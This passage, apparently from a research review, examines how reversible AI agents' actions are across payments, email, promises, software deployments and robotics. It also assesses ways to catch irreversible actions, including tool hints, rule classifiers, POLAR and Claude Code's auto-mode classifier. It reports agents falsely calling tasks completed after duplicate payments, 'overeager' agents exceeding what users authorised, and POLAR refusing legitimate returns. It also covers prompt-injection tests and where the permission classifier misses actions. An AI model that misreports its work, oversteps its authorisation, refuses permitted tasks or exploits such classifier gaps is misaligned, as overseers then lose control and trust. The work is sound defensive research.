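Experiments with nine models in a simulated set of services supported this. The strongest models repeated a payment or other change in 0.5% of cases when it had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Letting the agents attach a key to every such request cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 late requests with the same key, and none caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key when it tried again, and both retries caused a duplicate. Waiting was less effective. With delays of up to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour before checking reached the right result in 84% of cases and took about 50 minutes on average. A harness that attached keys automatically reached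 the right result in 94% of cases and took a minute and a half.

The harness should therefore create one key for each intended payment, store it where restoring a checkpoint can't erase it, and use it for every attempt at that payment. This only works with services that accept keys, and many don't. A key prevents duplicate payments, but it doesn't correct a wrong amount or make a payment reversible.

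### Whether engineering can make every action reversible

Fokou claims that, with state saved in advance, "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." If that domain means everything the system can restore, the claim is true by definition. If it means everything on the user's own computer, Chronicle falls short, because its copies expire and it makes them only for actions that it recognises as destructive. Fokou includes database writes in the general principle, but the description of Chronicle mentions only files and configurations. The evaluation measures how well the system blocks attacks, how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it decides, but not how well it recovers.

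Larger storage and more complete copies could close many of these gaps. But some actions are meant to be irreversible. If a customer asks the shop to erase her personal data and the shop keeps a hidden copy so the agent can restore it, it hasn't done what she asked. The shop can delay the erasure briefly in case of a mistake, but eventually it has to delete the copy too.

Fokou also acknowledges that the claim doesn't extend to external systems, since a rollback may not reverse a sent email, a published message or a call to another company's service. A harness can hold the email, check it and leave time to cancel it, but this only delays the commit. For irreversible external actions, Fokou recommends fixed rules that require a person's approval first.

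## Messages, promises, payments, deployments and physical actions

The email telling Ms Lind that the shop will refund her lost order is a message, a promise and the first step towards a payment. Each becomes final at a different moment. The shop can't recall the message once her email provider accepts it, the promise binds the shop once she has read it, and the money is hard to recover once it reaches her. Software releases and physical work follow different rules.

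*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that messages and payments often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own what it has changed. The survey covers 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and only 27 offer any way to roll something back.

### Messages

A draft shows the wording, the attachments and the address, and a harness can sometimes check that the address exists. The IETF's *RFC 5321* (2008), the standard for transferring email, includes a command for checking an address with a server, though some servers disable it for security reasons. A sender can often check the address anyway by giving it to the server as the recipient and waiting for the server's response before sending the text. But some servers don't check addresses until later. A draft also doesn't show whether the address belongs to the intended person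 or how that person will react to the message.

A sender may have a short time to cancel an email after clicking "send". Gmail allows five seconds by default and up to 30 if the user changes a setting (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Cancelling turns the message back into a draft.

Under the standard, the receiving server accepts responsibility for delivering a message or passing it on when it has the full text and answers "250 OK". It must not then lose the message for a trivial reason such as a crash, and it must notify the sender if delivery fails. "250 OK" doesn't prove that Ms Lind has the email, because the address may turn out to be invalid or a spam filter may silently discard the message. The standard permits silent discarding but describes it as extremely dangerous. An agent that closes the case on "250 OK" may miss a failure notice that arrives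 an hour later. If the server answers too late, the sender may try again, and Ms Lind may receive the email twice.

Some email systems can delete a message after delivery. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes an Outlook function that removes the original from recipients' mailboxes and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. By default it also removes messages that people have already read, although the text in Outlook's dialog box still refers only to unread ones. It can't remove copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand. If a mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in searches for evidence.

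Recall works only inside one organisation, so the shop can't use it on the email to Ms Lind. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) announces a version that will work between organisations, but only if the recipient's organisation has put the sender's on an approved list.

An agent could easily misread the result of a recall. In Microsoft's record of message traffic, a recall request has the status "Failed" whether or not the recall succeeded, because the system discards the request either way. The actual outcome is in a separate field. An agent that reads only the status might apologize for a message nobody had seen, and so draw attention to it.

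Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it, and even an explicit correction may not cancel its influence. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read a news story that blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals in the water and later withdraws the accusation. Many readers still blame the company, and according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this can happen even when they remember the correction.

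In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a story of this kind, in which either journalists or bloggers made the claim and withdrew it. A withdrawal by the more credible source had more effect, but only when readers knew who the source was before they read it. The experiment tested corrections in a news story, not recalled emails. *Did he or didn't he?* describes the evidence as mixed when the false claim is about somebody's character.

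Still, the findings suggest how to write a correction. If the agent wrongly tells Ms Lind that the courier stole her parcel, the second email should begin by identifying a sender she has reason to trust, then explain where the parcel actually was. Hey and colleagues note that earlier studies found an alternative explanation weakens the influence of a false claim, though it often doesn't remove it. A recall without an explanation gives the reader even less reason to reconsider.

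### Promises

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes theories based on a power to bind oneself, a social convention, the expectations that a promise raises, or a joint commitment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held a theory of the first kind, held that a person who receives a promise gains "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's choice in that matter.

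This transfer of authority makes a promise hard to undo. De Kenessey argues in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation* that to promise is to propose a joint decision about what the speaker will do. The promise takes effect once the other person has recognised it and raised no objection, so Ms Lind doesn't have to reply. An offer, by contrast, takes effect only when the other person accepts it.

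An agent can therefore control when a message commits the shop through its wording. If it writes "We will refund your order", the shop is committed once the customer has read the message. Asking "Would you like a refund?" delays the commitment until the customer accepts. If the agent hasn't yet confirmed that the parcel is lost, it can write that the shop is looking into it, which commits the shop only to an investigation.

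On de Kenessey's account, a promise that nobody has read doesn't bind, so an employee who promises something to a colleague by email could avoid the obligation by recalling the email before the colleague reads it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Hallie Liberto that the obligation can begin before the other person takes up the promise.

Once a promise is binding, the person who received it has more power to end it than the person who made it. In one of de Kenessey's examples, somebody has promised their partner to wash the dishes and is now tired. The partner can end the obligation by saying not to worry about it, but the person who promised can only ask, and needs a clear yes. De Kenessey attributes this difference to each side's likely bias, since the person who promised has the burden of keeping the promise and so will be too eager to drop it. The shop's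 agent may likewise ask Ms Lind to release the shop from its promise, but it can't treat her silence as consent by writing "unless we hear from you, we will consider this withdrawn".

De Kenessey argues that coercion and deception prevent a promise from taking effect, because the person who receives it isn't deciding in good faith. If Ms Lind has her parcel and hides this to get the refund, the shop owes her nothing. If she honestly believes it is lost, the promise binds the shop, even if the agent confused her order with someone else's. An emergency can justify breaking a valid promise, but merely discovering that it was expensive does not.

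A promise is not reversible, because the principal can't cancel it alone. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale it would belong at least in R3, because recovery needs another person. The principal usually deals with a mistaken promise by keeping it. If the agent promised a refund of 60 euros, that limits the loss. But if the agent promised that a dress would arrive before Saturday's wedding and the warehouse is empty, the shop can't keep the promise, and money may not make up for breaking it.

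Designers of software agents have defined a more flexible kind of commitment. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes it as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* is committed to the creditor *y* to bring about condition *p*, and the group *G* supplies the rules and settles disputes. If the shop and Ms Lind deal through an online marketplace, the marketplace is *G*. Singh defines six operations on commitments.

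| Operation | Who can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The shop commits to refund 60 euros |
| Discharge | The debtor, by bringing about *p* | The shop pays the 60 euros |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's policy allows it | The shop withdraws within a period set by the marketplace |
| Release | The creditor or the group | Ms Lind says she no longer wants the money |
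| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | The courier takes over the debt |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Ms Lind passes her claim to her sister |

Commitments differ from ordinary promises mainly in having a cancel operation. A group's policy may forbid cancelling, allow it at will, or allow it only under a condition, such as that another commitment has also ended. Singh considered the terms for revoking a commitment as important as the conditions for satisfying it. If a marketplace let shops withdraw any refund promise within an hour, they would have a real undo only because customers had accepted that rule beforehand. Ms Lind only read an ordinary email, which doesn't mean she accepted such a rule.

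Making a commitment conditional is another way to keep it cancellable. Suppose the shop writes that it will refund 12 euros if Ms Lind returns a broken mug. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* summarises a life cycle in which this commitment is "conditional" until she returns the mug and "detached" afterwards. The shop can end the commitment without violating it while it is conditional, but cancelling after the mug has arrived is a violation. The model leaves out a morally important case, in which Ms Lind has already paid the postage but the parcel is still on its way.

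Delegating a commitment may not free the shop from it. In the 1999 version, delegating shifts the debtor's role to somebody else. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, adds that the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. If the shop's agent asks the courier's agent to pay Ms Lind and the courier's agent doesn't, she can still hold the shop responsible.

An agent can also break a promise by forgetting it. A model that emails a customer to promise a refund may have no record of the promise a week later, when the refund is due. Ding and colleagues treat open commitments as a list the system has to store and keep current, separately from what it remembers about the customer. They also warn that an agent may resume a commitment that somebody has already cancelled.

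A Canadian case illustrates who is responsible for an automated statement. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked two flights, applied within that period, and learned that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

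In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible, but the tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It based liability on negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care that a statement is accurate when somebody reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a promise or a contract.

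The chatbot's answer linked to a page on Air Canada's site that gave the correct rule. That did not help the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A representative later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update would protect later customers but would not reverse the payment Moffatt had already made.

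The airline could have found this error beforehand by comparing the chatbot's answer with its own page, but previewing the answer would not have shown who would rely on it or how much that person would spend. The tribunal ordered compensation 15 months after the flights. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, close to what Moffatt would have got back if the chatbot had been right, and 812.02 dollars in total with interest and fees.

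The decision has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, so a company that produced clear terms might do better.

### Payments

A card payment happens in steps, and backing out becomes more expensive along the way. At authorisation, the customer's bank checks the card and reserves the amount, but no money moves. At capture, the shop claims the reserved amount. At settlement, usually a day or more later, the money moves between the banks. A refund is a new payment in the opposite direction.

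An agent might charge a customer 120 euros for a 12-euro mug. If it has only authorised the payment, the shop can cancel and the customer pays nothing, although the hold may make part of her balance unavailable for a few days. Once the payment has been captured, the shop has to refund 108 euros, and many payment companies keep their fee on the original charge. If the fee is 1.5%, the shop loses 1.62 euros on the excess. The error is therefore compensable for the shop, but if the charge caused the customer's rent payment to fail, the refund doesn't undo that failure.

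After the agent authorises a payment, the harness can delay the capture until a person or a program has compared the amount with the order. Many shops have their payment company capture payments immediately, which leaves no time for this check between the two steps.

Cardholders can also dispute a payment through their bank, often months later, and get the money back through a chargeback. An agent that receives card payments therefore can't treat settled payments as final. An agent that pays by card has some protection, mainly against fraud and goods that never arrive. If it orders the wrong printer from an honest dealer, getting a refund depends on the dealer's returns policy.

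An instant bank transfer becomes final almost immediately. In the euro area, the money normally reaches the other account within ten seconds, at any hour, and the payer can't withdraw the order after that. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree, and a fraudster will already have moved it.

The choice of payment method can protect a shop's money better than any later attempt to recover it. Suppose somebody posing as Ms Lind writes that she has changed banks and gives a new account number for her refund. If the agent makes an instant transfer to that account, the shop will probably lose the money and still owe Ms Lind 60 euros. If the agent refunds the card she paid with, the money goes back to her whatever the impostor wrote.

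Several checks let an agent partly rehearse a payment. Before a transfer, a bank can compare the name the payer enters with the account holder's name and tell the payer whether they match, nearly match or differ. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check since October 2025, and many British banks offer it too. It exposes a mistyped account number or an impostor whose account is in another name, but not an impostor who has opened an account under a matching name. It also doesn't catch a wrong amount, such as 600 euros instead of 60, or a refund the shop already paid yesterday. To catch those errors, the agent has to check the order and the list of earlier refunds.

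Payment companies also offer test modes, in which a developer uses made-up card numbers and no money moves. Developers can use them to check whether a shop's software responds properly when a bank refuses a card, but not whether Ms Lind's bank will refuse hers, because her bank takes no part in the test. They also can't use them to find out whether a particular real payment is for the wrong amount, because the amounts in a test are made up.

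An agent can compensate for a currency exchange by changing the money back, but this doesn't fully reverse it. If a bank takes 1% each way, an agent that changes 1,000 euros into dollars and immediately back has 980.10 euros left. If it waits a week, the exchange rate may have moved, so nobody can know in advance how much changing back will cost.

Before an instant transfer, the agent can preview the amount, the fee and the name on the account. But whether the shop gets the money back depends largely on what the recipient does with it, which the agent can't preview.

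### Deployments to shared systems

Suppose the agent releases a new version of the shop's checkout program. A staging system shows whether the program works with test data, and a gradual rollout shows how well it works for a few real customers. If it fails, the shop can roll back by directing customers to the old version, often within a minute. This restores the program but doesn't undo what the new version did in the meantime. Orders it recorded at the wrong price stay wrong, and customers keep the confirmations it sent them.

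Rollback also works only if the old program can still use the data. A data migration, a change in how a database stores its records, can prevent this. Say the old checkout kept first names and surnames in separate fields, and the new version merges them into one and deletes the originals. After a rollback, the old program tries to read a surname field that no longer exists.

The shop can't reliably reverse the merge either. The merged field doesn't record where each surname begins, and the surname is one word in "Anna Maria Lind" but two in "Juan García López". Restoring a backup would bring back the old fields but erase every order placed since. If the shop takes 200 orders a day and discovers the problem after two days, it would lose 400 orders.

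A trial on a copy of the database might merge every name correctly and still not reveal this problem, unless the trial includes the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi argue that an available undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Among other things, they want someone to have verified the recovery path. For a migration, that means running the change on a copy, adding some new orders, rolling back, and checking that the old program still works and the new orders are still there.

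Engineers can keep a migration reversible for longer by splitting it into steps. They first add the merged field and leave the old ones in place. The program then writes every new name to both the old and merged fields, while a separate job copies the existing names across. Next, the program starts reading from the merged field. The shop can return to the old version at any of these points because the old fields are still complete. Engineers delete the old fields last, perhaps weeks later, and this step is irreversible. An agent could reasonably do the earlier steps alone and ask a person before the deletion.

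Published packages are hard to roll back for a different reason. A package is code that programmers download, usually from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript), and build into their own programs. Automated systems at other companies may download a new version within minutes of its release. The publisher can't delete those copies and often doesn't know who has them.

Withdrawing a package can cause damage. In March 2016 a programmer removed the package left-pad from npm. It contained only 11 lines of code, but so many other packages relied on it that software builds failed around the world until npm restored it. Under npm's present rules, a publisher can freely withdraw a package only in the first 72 hours, and only if no other public package depends on it. Even then, nobody can reuse the version number. The registries for Python and Rust let a publisher "yank" a version. New projects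 then normally skip it, but projects that already name that exact version can still get it.

The usual remedy is to publish a corrected version under a higher number and attach a warning to the old one. This works for programmers who update. If the package contained a secret, such as a password for the shop's database, the shop should change the password at once, which makes the leaked one useless. Most disclosed information, such as Ms Lind's medical history, can't be made useless this way.

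A dry run is particularly useful before publishing a package. npm can list the files the package would contain without publishing it, so the publisher can spot a forgotten file of passwords. Publishers can also run the tests of some well-known packages that depend on theirs. But much of the software that uses a package is private, so no rehearsal covers all of it.

### Physical actions

A robot that moves a cup from a table to a shelf can usually move it back, but it can't undo a cut in a board. The cup may end up two millimetres from where it stood, which rarely matters. Waghmare and Sufi label all physical changes R3, which is cautious but doesn't separate changes that can be reversed from those that can't.

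Moving the cup may also be irreversible if the robot drops it. The cup may break, and if it was full, coffee may spill into someone's laptop. Classifying actions on the assumption that they will succeed therefore overstates how reversible they are.

If a robot cuts a board too long, it can trim the board, but if it cuts the board too short, the shop needs another one. Carpenters therefore often cut a piece slightly too long and then trim it. Cutting also turns some wood into dust. If the blade removes three millimetres, the two pieces of a two-metre board add up to 1.997 metres, so even a perfect glue joint wouldn't restore the original.

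A glued joint becomes permanent gradually. For the first few minutes, the robot can slide the parts apart and wipe them clean. Once the glue has hardened, pulling them apart may tear the wood. A harness that checks the alignment while the glue is wet can correct a mistake easily, but an hour later it can only report the mistake. If standard parts break, the loss is limited to the price of new ones, but the original leg of an inherited chair can't be replaced.

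Given accurate measurements, a computer simulation can reliably show whether a robot arm can reach a cup and whether its elbow will hit a lamp. It is less reliable at predicting what happens when the arm touches an object, because the forces depend on properties that are hard to measure with a camera, such as weight, softness and friction.

The arithmetic of a simple grip shows why. Two fingers press on opposite sides of a cup of mass *m*, each with a force *N*. The friction at each finger can support at most μ*N*, where μ is a number describing how well the surfaces grip each other. To hold the cup, the robot needs

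2μ*N* ≥ *mg*, or *N* ≥ *mg* / (2μ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A cup of 0.3 kilograms weighs 2.94 newtons. If the simulation assumes that μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.94 newtons. The agent adds a safety margin of half and chooses 4.41 newtons, and in the simulation the cup stays put every time. But if the real cup is wet and μ is only 0.2, each finger needs 7.36 newtons, and the cup slips. The simulation has calculated correctly from a wrong number.

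Squeezing harder doesn't always work. If the cup is paper and collapses at 6 newtons, no grip of this kind will hold it while it is wet. A simulation with a rigid cup wouldn't show this either.

One remedy is to simulate many possible cups. If the agent tries the 4.41-newton grip with values of μ spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the cup slips whenever μ is below one third, which is about 22% of the time. This is more useful than a single success because the agent learns that the outcome depends on friction, which it doesn't know. But the 22% depends on the chosen range, which excludes an oily cup with a μ of 0.1.

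The robot can get better information from the cup itself. It can lift the cup one centimetre above the table, check whether it slips, and put it down again if it does. A fall from that height will probably do no harm. This rehearsal on the real object is possible because the first centimetre of the movement is nearly reversible.

A robot can't try the first centimetre of a cut and then undo it, because even a shallow cut leaves a mark. It can practise on scrap wood, and an offcut from the same board is the best guide to the board's hardness. But there may be a knot or an old nail where the real cut will go. A scan could find the nail, so it can serve as a substitute check. Testing a glue joint has a similar limit, because the surest way to learn how much load a joint can bear is to break it. The robot can break a trial joint instead, but the real one may have more dust or less glue.

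Stopping a robot doesn't undo its actions either. Cutting the power may leave a board half sawn, and some grippers open when they lose power and drop what they are holding. A harness that can halt a robot needs information about which positions are safe to stop in. Neither stopping the robot nor reversing its movements will heal a person it has injured.

### The five cases compared

Each case includes something that nobody can either preview with confidence or undo afterwards, shown in the last column.

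| Case | What a rehearsal can show | When it becomes final | Undo or compensation | What has neither property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Wording, attachments and address | When the recipient's server accepts it | Cancelling during a delay; recall inside one organisation; a correction | What readers conclude, remember and pass on |
| Promise | Whether the text agrees with the principal's own rules | When the recipient has understood it and not objected | Release by the recipient; otherwise keeping it or paying damages | What the recipient gives up in reliance on it |
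| Payment | Amount, fee and often the account holder's name | By card, in stages and open to dispute for months; by instant transfer, within seconds | Cancelling before capture; a refund; a request to the recipient | Whether the recipient of a mistaken instant transfer will return it |
| Deployment | Behaviour on test data, on a copy and with a few customers | When the migration deletes old data or others download the package | Returning to the old program; a corrected version | Effects on outside users and their private software |
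| Physical action | Reach and collisions; contact only roughly | When the material breaks, is cut or sets | Moving the object back; replacing it | Hidden flaws in a unique object, and injuries |

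## Detecting an action that cannot be undone before it runs

A harness can stop an irreversible action only if it detects the action before the tool call runs. Developers and researchers have tried five ways to do this: labelling tools, writing rules about arguments and earlier calls, searching for a sequence of actions that would restore the earlier state, having a second model judge the call, and training a system on experience. The shop's mistaken deletion, which would remove 40,000 orders instead of 40, shows how these methods differ.

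### Labels supplied with the tool

Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers tools to the harness, and the server's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The protocol's schema defines the hints as follows.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
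| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

If a developer leaves out all four hints, the harness should assume the tool can destroy data and reach the outside world. Many servers come without hints, and not every harness applies these cautious defaults strictly, according to a post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). Harnesses most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A harness may run a read-only tool immediately but show the user a list of files before a destructive tool deletes them.

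None of the hints indicates whether a call can be undone. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its developer can correctly mark it as non-destructive, even though the message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. A tool that overwrites a file is destructive even if the old text can be restored from version control.

A harness can still estimate reversibility by combining the hints. In Waghmare and Sufi's mapping, a read-only tool gets R0 (no effect), and any other open-world tool gets R4 (irreversible). Of the remaining tools, non-destructive ones get R1 (restorable) and destructive ones get R3 (hard to recover). No combination gives R2 (compensable), because the hints don't record whether a refund or cancellation exists or what it would cost.

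Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of the 536 tools in their registry. The class derived from the hints matched the registry's label for 363 tools. For the other 118, the derived class was higher than the label for 85 and lower for 33. All 13 tools labeled compensable were among those 118, with a derived class of irreversible for 11 and restorable for two.

A harness that asks a human from R2 upwards would treat 61 tools differently depending on whether it used the hints or the registry. It would ask about 41 of them only if it used the hints, and about the other 20 only if it used the registry. The registry labels 14 of those 20 as irreversible, and ten of the 14 carried a read-only hint. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the registry, since its labels are drafts and Sufi's own review matched only about half of a sample.

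A dishonest developer can also mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. When the project first discussed hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a harness could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that it should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the protocol's July 2026 revision, requires a harness to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each harness decides which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user has installed.

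If an unknown server marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user answers an unnecessary question, but if it marks a destructive tool as read-only, the user may lose files. A harness can therefore act on a destructive label from any server, but should rely on a read-only label only when there is good reason to trust the server.

Even an accurate hint describes the whole tool, not a particular call. The shop's database tool would probably carry a destructive hint, so the harness would stop the deletion of 40,000 orders. It would also stop the correct deletion of 40 orders and, if the same tool handles reading, a simple count. The project's working group on hints is considering whether the harness or server should evaluate some hints when the tool is called.

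### Rules about arguments and earlier calls

Unlike a fixed hint, a rule can use the arguments of a call. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier checks its rules in order and applies the first that matches. It lowers a tool's class only for narrowly described arguments. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the call keeps its original class.

The rules look for evidence that a call is harmless, because a search for dangerous words is easy to defeat. Consider this query:

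`SELECT tidy_orders()`

A database query can delete data even if it begins with SELECT, the command for reading, and doesn't contain the word DELETE. For example, it may call a function stored in the database, such as tidy_orders, that deletes orders. The classifier can miss this because it doesn't receive the function's code. Some databases offer more reliable protection. In PostgreSQL, for example, the harness can run the query in a read-only transaction, and the database will then reject the hidden deletion.

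Rules of this kind mostly err on the side of caution. For example, they treat a newly installed weather tool as irreversible until somebody describes it. They can also treat an irreversible action as reversible if a rule's author overlooks an effect.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested their session guard, which treats any call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible once the agent has read data. They used recordings of 2,158 runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,112 from *τ²-Bench* and 1,046 from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They counted the calls at which each policy would have stopped to ask. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link its success to a particular action.

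| Policy | Attack-linked actions stopped, out of 29 | Stops in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, counting web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard stopped 11 more attacks than the rule about writes and interrupted the harmless runs only nine more times. But when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads instead of possible leaks, the guard stopped the same number of attacks as the simpler rule. The replay is good evidence that a harness should watch web visits after an agent has read private data, but it doesn't show that the guard recognises irreversible actions better in general. The 29 actions are also only those the researchers could trace.

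The guard would also have interrupted about 22% of the 8,761 calls in harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a question. The test used an empty list of approved destinations, so a company that listed its usual websites might see fewer stops. Letting agents append text to a file without asking, provided the harness had saved the original, reduced the number of stops in harmless runs by only one.

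The replay measures when a policy would ask a person, but not how much harm it would prevent. The recording continues unchanged after a stop, whereas a live agent might have tried something else, and the person might have approved the attack.

### Searching for a way back

The POLAR system tries to construct a way to undo an action before allowing it, using entries a person has written for each tool. Kang and colleagues chose handwritten entries so that people could inspect the assumptions behind each decision.

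When the agent proposes a change, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far. It then takes the proposed calls in reverse order, looks up the possible undos for each, and checks their conditions against the current state. It combines the undos into complete recovery plans, discards plans that score below its threshold, and picks the remaining plan with the smallest total loss. If no plan remains, POLAR blocks the call and records the step that caused the failure. The search uses no language model, so the operator can trace every refusal to a written entry.

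POLAR doesn't carry out the undo or simulate the state after the action, so it may approve a baggage change that the airline forbids undoing. It may also approve a call it should have blocked if an entry is missing, such as when the author records that a cancellation tool compensates for a booking but forgets that the booking also sends a confirmation email.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on 50 tasks in each of the airline, retail and telecom domains of *τ²-Bench*, with three attempts per task. POLAR improved the average reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Its clearest gains were in the airline tasks, where the four weakest models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.29 to 0.47. The two strongest models scored lower with POLAR.

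In retail, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, and gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods there, because they have effects outside the shop's system. Customers may legitimately ask for these, so refusing them probably explains much of the loss. Across all three subjects, POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 52% because it found no way to undo them completely and 48% because they had an outside effect. Nobody labelled these calls as harmful or harmless, so the reward doesn't show how many mistakes POLAR prevented.

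Kang and colleagues also removed some types of entry and repeated the airline tasks with Qwen3-8B. The full system raised the reward by 0.080, and a version that accepted only exact inverses raised it by 0.087. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so the second version refused nearly every change. The difference is well within the margin of error, and each version had its own comparison run. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that searching for an undo works better than refusing almost everything. One possible explanation is that weak models often make changes that the airline's policy forbids, in which case any refusal helps.

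Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer before an irreversible action instead of refusing it. It approves the call if any of the customer's last three messages contains a word such as "yes", "ok" or "proceed". A customer who wrote "OK, thanks" about something else could therefore approve a cancellation. In English, a preceding "not" or "don't" cancels the match, but the matching for Korean has no such check. The researchers withheld the results for the version that asks because their archived figures conflicted.

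Hints, argument rules and POLAR would probably all stop the shop's deletion. They would also stop the correct deletion of 40 orders, because it is just as irreversible. To tell the two apart, the harness has to compare the action with what the owner asked for.

### A second model as judge

Claude Code's auto mode makes this comparison with a language model. It replaces most permission requests with a classifier that assesses whether a call is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version of March 2026.

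Many calls never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything run at once, as do calls covered by the user's own narrow rules. The harness sets aside broader rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked. It also allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them through version control, but version control can't show what changed in a file it has never tracked.

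The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web fetches and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results. Otherwise the agent's reasoning might lead the classifier to treat a deletion as safe when it isn't, and an attacker's text on a web page might influence it. But without this information, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

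The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block the call when in doubt. If it blocks the call, the second stage examines the same material and reasons through the decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that don't.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions and artificial attempts to leak data. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches".

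| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Artificial leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample consists of actions that employees denied or somebody flagged later, so it may leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

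Even if the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless calls, most of its blocks can be unnecessary. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. This is tolerable because the agent can continue the task after a block. It receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

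In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which replaces the shared history of the code. The classifier counted the request as permission, although the user had said nothing about replacing history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

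*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 128 prompts with this kind of ambiguity, in which the user's goal is clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. The shop's deletion is ambiguous in the same way. The owner asked the agent to delete test orders, and the command deletes orders. Even if the agent had counted the 40,000 rows first, the classifier wouldn't have seen the number, because it doesn't receive tool results.

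Anthropic has since added some of the missing facts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the harness checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. Partly because of such additions, the classifier missed 7% of artificial attacks in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12%. In a separate test, it blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands.

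These later figures don't show that the 17% has improved, because the tests used different kinds of action. A planted command is typically meant to be clearly dangerous, while an overeager action looks like a reasonable step towards the user's goal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Learning from experience

A system can also learn which actions lead to a dead end. Most of this research comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) learned a reset value function, which estimates how well the system can return to where it started. Waghmare and Sufi note that learned resets can keep a system out of states it can't reliably leave. Earlier planning research defined a reversible action as one with a way back to the earlier state, and a reset value function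 estimates the same property without a written description of the world.

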